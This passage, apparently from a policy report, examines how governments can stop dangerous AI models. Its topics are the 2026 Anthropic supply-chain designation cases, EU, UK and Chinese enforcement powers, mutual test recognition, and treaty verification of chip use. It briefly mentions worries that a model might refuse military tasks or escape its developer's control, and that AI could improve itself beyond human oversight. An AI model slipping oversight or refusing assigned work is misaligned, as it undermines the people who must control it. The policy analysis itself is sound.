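| Law | A 2011 law on sensitive military systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does openly limiting a model count? | No, the law is about covert sabotage | Yes, training in limits can "manipulate" a product |
| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No, it was a response to a refused contract term |
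| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No, it should have had notice beforehand | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to contest were enough |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin relied heavily on the officials' own words. Hegseth attacked Anthropic's "sanctimonious rhetoric" in his announcement. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The main technical concern in the memo was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but Anthropic has no access to the models once the Pentagon has installed them, and the government eventually dropped the claim. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no when asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

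The appeals court's majority agreed that the Constitution protected Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion had harmed the company. But it found no causal link between the advocacy and the exclusion, according to the opinion quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. The talks continued even after a long essay by Amodei in January 2026, and the Pentagon acted only after the company's final refusal.

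This timeline is good evidence that speech alone would not have led to the designation. It is weaker evidence that speech played no part, because Anthropic's final refusal was itself a public statement criticising the Pentagon's position, so the timing cannot separate the two. The Pentagon could also have responded to a failed negotiation by buying from someone else. Hegseth's ban on private business with Anthropic went much further, and the government later conceded that no statute authorised it. (The appeals court was reviewing only the formal designation, not that ban.)

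The courts also seem to disagree about whether Anthropic could interfere with military systems, but they were mostly considering different risks. Anthropic can't reach a model that the Pentagon is already running, but it could train the next one to refuse certain tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought officials could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage" as expected. That worry is fair, but the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models whose workings are opaque. The same argument could therefore exclude almost any AI supplier.

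Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that contractors would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a threat to national security. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority looked at what a supplier does to its product, not why. On that reading, the same law can cover a company that openly refuses to build a surveillance tool and a spy who hides a fault in one. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the court relied on a dictionary even though Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

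Anthropic's victory in California is therefore of limited use. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so military contractors still have to keep Claude out of the work it covers (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

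### What is proved and what is inferred

Some abuse of power is beyond serious dispute. Hegseth announced a ban he had no authority to impose, and the memo justifying the designation was wrong about its main technical point. Retaliation is less certain. One court found it after studying the full record, so it is much more than a suspicion, but a higher court elsewhere in the country looked at many of the same events and disagreed.

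No court has decided whether the June export-control order was also retaliation. Rozenshtein notes that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. The government also left comparable models such as GPT-5.5 alone. But a different department issued the order, and the warning came from Amazon, which competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it and so had something to lose. Rasser says an objective observer could reasonably conclude that personal animosity played a part, which is a fair inference but not an established fact.

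The evidence of favouritism is weaker. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei said Anthropic was out of favour partly because it had not supported Trump. But a rival willing to accept the Pentagon's terms would probably have won the work even without favouritism.

The precedent a government sets may matter more than its motives. R Street argues that once a government has used export controls in this way, any later administration can use them against whichever company it finds inconvenient. Even if officials use the power carefully in 2026, their successors could misuse it in 2030.

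### Decisions by executives alone

If the government has no power over dangerous models, someone else decides what happens to them. In April, Anthropic announced that it would give its Mythos model, one of the world's best hacking tools, to selected organisations for defending software. Its executives chose the organisations. They briefed senior officials first, but no law required them to. Many people would approve of Anthropic's choice, and of its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but they might feel differently if a chief executive with other values had the same freedom.

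Hegseth's complaint that a private company wanted a "veto" over the military is therefore partly justified. It would be better for Congress to set the limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those limits would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, and voters could vote out the legislators who wrote them.

Companies can also block or steer public intervention. Lobbying and election spending influence which laws pass and who writes them. Private access to officials can work much faster. In May 2026, for example, Trump shortened the planned review of frontier models soon after industry leaders complained. Expertise gives companies a less visible kind of influence. Anthropic taught officials about Mythos and spent its own money helping to secure critical software. This was useful, but officials who learn about a model mainly from its developer will tend to see its dangers as the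 developer does.

Capture by the industry can start with an official who hopes for a job at a large AI company. The government can also capture companies, which then serve whoever is in office. A developer that needs permission for its next model has a good reason to accept a surveillance contract or keep quiet about a bad policy. In the California case, trade associations for government contractors said their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate.

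Both kinds can happen together. A company might support the administration in public, and the administration might then treat the company's competitors more strictly, with no need for a written agreement.

Rasser argues that decisions are open to capture even without an institution. When a competitor's private report can lead to an order like the one in June, outcomes depend on which executives have direct access to which secretaries. A new agency would at least have procedures that outsiders could check.

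The argument is persuasive against having no institution, but Rasser goes too far in saying that an agency's risk of capture is "strictly less". A new agency might also have more power to misuse. Suppose it halves the share of decisions that serve a private interest from 40% to 20%, but each of those decisions does three times as much harm because the agency's powers are broader. Total harm then rises by half. An agency also adds to the risk if a chief executive can still phone a secretary who has other powers to use. Rasser proposes protections that would help with the first problem, including conflict-of-interest rules, a waiting period before officials can join the industry, funding from Congress instead of company fees, and a date when the agency would end unless Congress renewed it. The second problem calls for an exclusivity clause like the one in the FRONTIER Act.

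### Amodei's case for a power to block models

Days before the June order, Amodei published an essay arguing that the government should be able to block or deter a model's deployment if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. As Rozenshtein reports, Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". The government needs the power to block because a developer could otherwise read an alarming assessment and release the model anyway, but without the protection, officials could use that power as Hegseth used his.

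Anthropic, Amodei's company, would benefit from such a law in several ways. It already spends heavily on testing, so a duty to test would add less to its costs than to a newer competitor's. A law covering every frontier developer would also stop rivals from gaining ground by being less careful. And because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it had an obvious interest in protection from political favouritism.

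These interests are a reason to examine the details closely, but they don't make the proposal wrong. The power would apply to Anthropic's own most capable models, and would probably have applied to Fable 5. The important question for a legislature is who chooses the outside assessors, because letting developers choose them would leave much of the decision with the companies. A power over deployment would also do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

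### What safeguards would have changed

The table lists several safeguards legislators can choose from, with rough judgements of what each would have changed in the two 2026 disputes and how much it would slow an emergency order.

| Safeguard | Likely effect in 2026 | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| Written findings | Officials would have had to describe the danger and explain why milder measures would not work | An hour or two for a short version |
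| Independent validation | An engineer could have corrected the Pentagon's belief about access to Claude, and another could have tested Amazon's claim | Days, or none if it follows the order |
| Expiry dates | Little: the June order ended within 19 days, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its designation in June | None at first |
| Fast court review | A judge could have seen the June evidence while the models were still offline | None if the order stays in force meanwhile |
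| Fixed terms for officials | None, because cabinet secretaries made both decisions | None |
| Several approvals | Little if all the approvers worked for the same secretary, more if one was independent | A few hours |
| Publication | Customers would have learned the reasons for the June order from the government instead of from leaks | None, since it can follow the order |
| Compensation | Anthropic or its customers might have recovered some losses | None directly, but officials may hesitate |

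Only written findings and several approvals have to come before the order, and a law could waive both for a one-day pause.

Written safeguards are not enough. The 2011 law already required Hegseth to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to tell Congress which ones he had considered. He signed statements that no such measures were available, but Judge Lin found no sign that anyone had considered any. The Pentagon's rules also called for a risk assessment from its intelligence chief, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with the company he was assessing.

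Judge Lin held that these failures could have affected the result. According to the rehearing petition quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the appeals court treated the shortfalls in the case before it as harmless because a fuller process would not have changed Hegseth's mind. If that reasoning stands, the procedure will matter less when an official is more determined. Congress could avoid this by passing a law under which an order without the required findings lapses automatically.

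An urgency clause can weaken safeguards too. The 2018 law let Hegseth act first and hear Anthropic's objections later because he declared the matter urgent. Yet the Pentagon gave itself 180 days to remove the company's products. Such a clause could require officials to explain what would go wrong during the few days a warning would take.

Courts can move fairly quickly when they want to. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the measures 17 days after Anthropic sued. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation, citing an active military conflict, and it decided the case 200 days after it was filed. Even at Judge Lin's pace, a ruling on the June order would have come only around the time the government lifted it. A deadline of about a week would have brought a ruling while the order was still in force.

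A fixed term is useful only if the official who holds it also decides whether to intervene. Even then, it may not protect the official. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from dismissal by the president, and the same might apply to a single head of an AI agency.

Trump and Hegseth announced their measures on social media before the Pentagon had written any findings, which spread an accusation without the evidence for it. The government should publish its reasons, but temporarily withhold any details that would help an attacker.

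Compensation is the hardest to design. Even if Anthropic wins, it cannot recover damages from the government, so officials can impose a mistaken order without any cost to their own budget. But a government that had to pay for every mistake might ignore the alarms that mattered, since about 85% of alarms were false in the earlier example of a test for dangerous models. It would be safer to pay only when officials lacked reasonable evidence at the time. Customers arguably deserve payment more often than developers do, because they had no part in creating the danger.

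### Free speech, property and secret evidence

One of developers' two main free-speech arguments against a stop order is that officials issued it to punish criticism. The two courts asked similar questions about this. Judge Lin asked whether Anthropic's speech was a substantial motive and, if so, whether the government would have done the same without it. The second question is important for stop orders because officials may dislike a company and still be right that its model is dangerous, so a chief executive's insults should not make a model immune. Officials could best show good faith by treating other models with the same abilities in the same way.

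The other argument is that the model is itself expression. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) argues that refusing a contract term is not speech, however principled the refusal. But it suggests that a company might have a claim if the government forced it to create custom expression, since language models are in a sense built out of expression. That claim would be stronger against an order to build a surveillance model than against an order to stop running one. A stop order aimed at particular opinions, such as a model's answers about an election, would be much harder to defend than one aimed at the model's ability to break into computers.

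Property claims look weaker. The Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use, but a stop order leaves the weights with their owner. In 1928 the Supreme Court let Virginia order owners to cut down cedar trees that spread a disease to apple orchards, without paying for the value of the trees. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically count as a taking. An AI developer might have a stronger claim if officials kept renewing a stop order for years, or seized the weights for their own use. Judge Lin did not decide Anthropic's property claim and relied instead on the harm to the company's reputation and the loss of its right to compete for government work.

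Courts can review emergency orders even when they rest on secret evidence, such as a report from a spy. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited earlier cases in which the government had to give an organisation notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing before labelling it a security threat. The government can act before taking these steps if it shows a specific need for urgency. A judge can also read secret evidence in private, though hearing only one side makes mistakes harder to spot.

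The government had little need for secrecy in the Anthropic case. It put its entire record on the public docket, and its crucial error was about how Anthropic delivers its software, a mistake the company could have corrected quickly. Officials may be able to share more of their evidence than they first assume.

A right to respond does not guarantee that an order ends. In August 2026 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the Pentagon had wrongly denied the Chinese sensor maker Hesai a proper chance to answer before labelling it a Chinese military company. The court sent the decision back to the Pentagon but left the label in place.

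## Intervening when the developer is in another country

Courts and procedures of this kind protect companies from their own government. In most countries, however, the AI models citizens use belong to foreign companies, so a government with good laws and careful officials may still be unable to stop a model that threatens the country.

Britain, for example, has one of the world's best AI testing bodies. But it has no developer of general-purpose models of its own and depends on American and Chinese ones, as Smith points out in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). (Google DeepMind is headquartered in London but belongs to an American company.) ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports an October 2026 speech in which the minister, Kanishka Narayan, called this a question of democratic power. Narayan argued that if the state can't control the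 technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents.

### Banning a model and stopping it

Any government can bar a model from its own market, but the model stays available in other countries. How much a ban helps depends on the danger. A ban removes most of the harm from a model that gives local patients bad medical advice. It does much less if the model helps criminals hack into hospitals, because an attacker abroad can still use the model against a hospital in the country that banned it.

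| Action | Who can take it | What it stops | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban the model from the market | Any state | Open sale and use in that country | Use abroad, and use by people who disguise their location |
| Shut down local data centres | The state where they stand | Copies running there | Copies running elsewhere |
| Order the developer to stop | The developer's home state, usually the United States or China | A hosted model, everywhere | Downloaded or stolen copies |
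| Withhold chips or chip-making equipment | States in the supply chain, such as Taiwan and the Netherlands | Some future data centres | Everything that already runs |

Withholding equipment, the option in the last row, gives a few smaller countries more influence than their AI industries alone would give them. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding equipment takes years to have much effect, so it is useless in an emergency.

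### What the European Union can order

The European Union (EU) has done the most to turn a large market into power over foreign developers. Its AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever that company is. Most developers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it, so officials have someone to send an order to. Four articles of the Act set out the main powers:

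- Under Article 91, the European Commission can require a developer to hand over documents and other information.
- Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm). It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts.
- Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
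- Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that refuses any of this up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Article 93 uses the word "request", but the fine for refusing makes it an order in practice. The maximum fine is about eleven days' revenue. A rich company could afford that, but it would still be breaking the law in one of its largest markets.

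The legal test is oddly looser for the strongest remedy. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". For a restriction, withdrawal or recall, Article 93 requires only that the step be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would presumably still expect good evidence. Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before a decision, but officials can shorten or skip this period if the matter is urgent.

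The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so the Commission has little power over a dangerous model that an American company is still training or testing. The July attack on Hugging Face involved such a model.

These enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that an amendment to the Act earlier that summer postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The amendment did not postpone the powers over general-purpose models. It also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material.

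The AI Office has already used the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date of the first requests as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and went to developers the Commission has not named. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. There is no public sign that the Commission has yet ordered anyone to restrict or withdraw a model.

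It may struggle to justify such an order quickly. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, as Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reports. The new powers to demand information might have helped the AI Office investigate the attack, but only once officials knew about it.

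### Britain's attempts to write a power

British politicians have tried to add a power over AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which is mainly about protecting essential services from hackers. The most drastic proposal came from Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament. Under his amendment, a minister could receive "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, in an "AI security or operational emergency", according to the text in *Alex Sobel's amendment* by ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that supporters had in mind catastrophic risks to lives, essential services or national security.

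A minister's power to switch off a dangerous model would be useful if the model were running in Slough, a town near London with many data centres, but the minister could not use it on a model running in Virginia.

The government preferred other approaches. In September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks. In October, ministers proposed a clause that would apply to developers anywhere in the world. According to Smith, if an energy company used a foreign model, the model's developer could count as a critical supplier to an essential service. The government could then inspect the developer, test its models or require the developer to test them, and impose sanctions if it refused.

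Jack Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, describes a narrower power in *Cyber security*, an opinion piece about a debate on the bill in late November. He writes that the AI clause lets the government gather information after an incident involving a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent, while reports of near misses are voluntary. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her with one. A foreign developer could easily dispute that the clause applies if ministers can't say what it covers.

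Parliament had not passed the bill by the start of December. The government has also declined to commit to a separate AI bill or to give the AI Security Institute a basis in law, according to Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. For now, the institute can test only the models that developers choose to show it.

Sobel has also introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to ban the development and operation of superintelligence in Britain. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* notes that the bill would also promote an international agreement. The ban could affect Google DeepMind's researchers in London, but Google could move the work to California, so promoting an international agreement matters more than the domestic ban.

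### China's power to suspend a service

China's rules, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, are shorter and have been in force since August 2023. Under Article 21, regulators can order a provider to correct a violation, and to suspend the service if it refuses or if the violation is serious. If a service from abroad breaks Chinese rules, Article 20 lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, have other agencies use "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

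Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop a model without offering it to the Chinese public, so the Measures, like the EU's AI Act, give officials much more power over a service than over training. They also deal largely with illegal content rather than with a model that escapes its developer's control. The Chinese government surely has less formal ways to stop a company in Beijing or Hangzhou, but foreign governments can't examine those in advance or rely on them.

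### What allies concluded from the June order

In June 2026, users outside the United States lost access to Claude Fable 5 because of a US government order over which their own governments had no say. Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, concludes that allied governments that build on American frontier AI are vulnerable because they depend on it. Washington had shown that it could cut off access immediately and worldwide, and foreign users had no meaningful way to appeal. Rostoum adds that the order angered Europeans while Chinese competitors gained ground.

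This is one analyst's opinion about one order, and Americans lost the model too. A later order that cut off only foreigners could be harder on allies, because officials in Washington would hear fewer complaints from voters and have less reason to restore the service quickly.

Allies also lost information when the Trump administration blocked testing bodies outside the United States from examining American frontier models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. By October, Britain's AI Security Institute had resumed testing, including of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. But the interruption shows how fragile its access is. A country that needs another government's permission to test a model may lose that permission when relations worsen, which is also when it would most want its own evidence.

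ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, written after members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers in September, argues that a power to stop foreign models would not address Britain's dependence on them. Britain would also need an alternative if the US government switched a model off. Training a frontier model in Britain would be very expensive. Keeping a capable open-weight model on British machines for essential services would be cheaper, but the best of these models are Chinese, so officials would have to test them for hidden faults first.

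### Accepting another country's tests

Few countries can afford to evaluate every frontier model, so they could agree to accept one another's tests. European and American regulators already accept each other's inspections of drug factories, though each still decides which drugs to approve. A similar agreement for AI could let a Dutch or Kenyan official act on a British evaluation without repeating months of work. The EU could begin without a treaty, since Article 92 of its AI Act already lets the AI Office appoint outside experts.

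It might also reduce delays. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. If one set of tests satisfied several regulators, developers would have less reason to make Europeans wait. (Some of those delays may have had other causes, such as privacy law.)

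The Boeing 737 MAX shows the risk of countries relying too heavily on a shared safety evaluation. Other countries' regulators had largely relied on the American regulator's approval, so they all missed the same fault. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first, Europe a day later, and the United States a day after that. China and Europe could act before the developer's home state because they had kept their own powers to ground the aircraft.

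Under a sensible agreement on AI, governments would share test results, but each would remain free to ban a model. They would need common testing standards, because a British test for hacking ability is of little use to a French official who doesn't know which tools the model had or how hard the testers tried. The agreement would also have to guarantee foreign testers access to models even when the developer's home government wanted to block them, because those are the cases that matter most.

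### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes to get an international agreement on such matters. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI was nearing a tipping point at which it could improve itself with little or no human involvement. Britain chairs the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four aims:

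- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first aim comes close to a right to intervene, but the announcement doesn't explain who could order a stop or what would happen to a country that ignored a danger. It provides for outside checks on developers, but doesn't include a way for governments to check one another. More detail may come soon, because the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

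The institute gave Burnham good reason for urgency. In a letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, it said it was highly uncertain about where AI was heading and that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham accepted that the world couldn't wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

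The United States is the main obstacle. In September, Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that the G20, including China and Russia, backed an American framework for light regulation that month. TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) adds that the framework favours existing regulators over new ones, and that members still disagree about oversight and safety. The Compact could fit within that framework, since an existing regulator can have the power to stop a model. But persuading these governments to accept limits on their own companies would be much harder than persuading them to use existing agencies.

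### What a mutual halt would require

An agreement to stop training the most advanced models would need far more than the Compact. MIRI has written a full draft, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues explain in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead the coalition as the first members of an executive council. Other countries would join for security and for access to AI infrastructure, or under pressure such as economic sanctions. The plan in *The Closing Window* is based on this draft.

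The main rules concern the number of operations in a training run:

- Below $10^{22}$ operations, anyone may train a model without permission.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$, the coalition must approve the run and monitor it.
- Above $10^{24}$, nobody may train a model.

The upper limit is very strict, at a hundredth of the threshold in the original FRONTIER Act and less than the computing power used for DeepSeek-R1, a leading model of early 2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

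To enforce these rules, countries would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a declared and monitored data centre. Intelligence agencies and police would search for undeclared chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the declared sites until monitoring built into the chips could reliably track their use.

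The 16-chip rule fits the training limits fairly well. If an H100 performs about $10^{15}$ useful operations a second, 16 of them would reach the upper limit in

$$\frac{10^{24}}{16 \times 10^{15}} \approx 6 \times 10^{7} \text{ seconds},$$

or about two years. They would reach the lower limit in about a week, so a small laboratory could break the approval rule unnoticed but would need patience to train anything larger. However, a hundred hidden groups that cooperated perfectly could reach the upper limit in a week too. Barnett suggests that internet providers might spot such cooperation from the data passing between the groups, though a skilled adversary could perhaps disguise it.

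Chip accounting would have to be extremely accurate. Suppose the world has 10 million chips like the H100 and inspectors lose track of 1% of them. The missing 100,000 would be enough for one of the largest training runs today, and only about 116 are needed to reach the treaty's upper limit in 100 days. A cheater would gain little from a run just above that limit, because the resulting model would be no better than existing ones. But because small violations need far fewer chips, inspectors would catch them much less reliably than large ones, and better training methods would steadily make them more dangerous.

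Military sites are another difficulty. Barnett points out that a government might keep many AI chips in secret facilities and refuse to let a rival's inspectors see them. It might also stockpile chips before the treaty took effect. A government that had done neither would still have to prove it.

### How far the arms-control comparison holds

Nuclear arms control shows that hostile states can inspect each other. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each inspect the other's nuclear forces up to 18 times a year, and each missile had its own identification number. AI chips, like missiles, are physical objects that inspectors can count.

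Almost everyone who owns a missile wants it for the same purpose, but the same AI chips can run a hospital's software and train a forbidden model on the same day. Uranium enrichment plants are a closer match, because they can make fuel for power stations or for bombs. International inspectors check which by measuring the uranium. Nobody yet has an equally trustworthy way to measure what a chip is doing.

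Anyone who has a finished model can make more copies of it, as with a germ but not a missile. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a discouraging precedent. It had no system of inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. That is another reason for an AI treaty to concentrate on training rather than on finished models.

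The Chemical Weapons Convention offers a partial answer to the problem of secret sites. Any member can demand an inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory at short notice, though the host may cover up equipment and documents unrelated to chemical weapons. No member used this right in the convention's first 25 years, partly because accusing another country is a serious diplomatic step. Frequent random inspections might work better in an AI treaty because they don't require an accusation.

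Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), reach a cautiously hopeful conclusion. They find that states could eventually check one another in six largely independent ways. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. If each way had a 30% chance of exposing a secret project, and the six really were independent, the chance that at least one did so would be

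$$1 - 0.7^6 \approx 0.88$$

No single method would have to be very good. But many of the devices don't exist yet or have never faced a determined attack, and a government that controlled both the site and its staff could perhaps defeat several methods at once. Baker and colleagues also warn that the system would need protection against abuse.

### The fear of handing over the lead

Trump's reason for refusing to slow down was that China would not. The fear is realistic if one country pauses alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

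Supporters of a treaty reply that verification is meant to solve this problem, since each country would slow down only while it could see that the other had slowed down too. Barnett adds that milder goals, such as slowing training or requiring particular safety methods, would need most of the same infrastructure, so building it doesn't commit anyone to a halt.

The reply deals well with secret cheating, provided the monitoring works, but it is weaker against a country that leaves the treaty openly. Rivals would know at once, but the departure would surprise them and start a race. The reply also can't compensate the leading country, since a halt would let others catch up with what it already knows. Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up the American lead, could expose sensitive information and would be costly for industry, and that the political will for it doesn't exist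 today. Even with perfect verification, a government that thinks its lead keeps it safe would lose a lot, while one that thinks the race could end in human extinction would see little value in being ahead.

Countries could build trust by starting with a smaller agreement. Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages. In an early stage, countries might declare their large data centres and report serious incidents to one another. If that stage failed, they would learn a good deal about whether a halt could work, and the failure would do little harm.

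### Threatening sabotage

Some strategists propose deterring rivals without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction", a term modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb data centres. Because each state would expect this, none would try. The idea is attractive because it requires no trust and no inspectors, and the paper argues that something like it already exists.

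The threat works only if both sides know what would provoke an attack. A missile launch is unmistakable, but a training run that is about to produce a dangerous system may look much like any other. A state that relied on spies would also face false alarms. Evidence that is right 15% of the time might justify pausing a model for a week, but it would be a terrible basis for bombing another country's data centre, especially if that country had nuclear weapons. Barnett and Scher rated the risk of war high in a world that relied on such threats.

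Sabotage might also fail. Destroying a data centre doesn't destroy copies of the weights stored elsewhere, and a state that expected an attack would hide its chips or put them underground, which would make a later treaty harder to verify. Enforcing a treaty might also require force, since Barnett mentions threats of force as one way to deal with a country that refuses to comply. But under a treaty, inspectors could question the suspected country and visit the site before anyone decided whether to attack.
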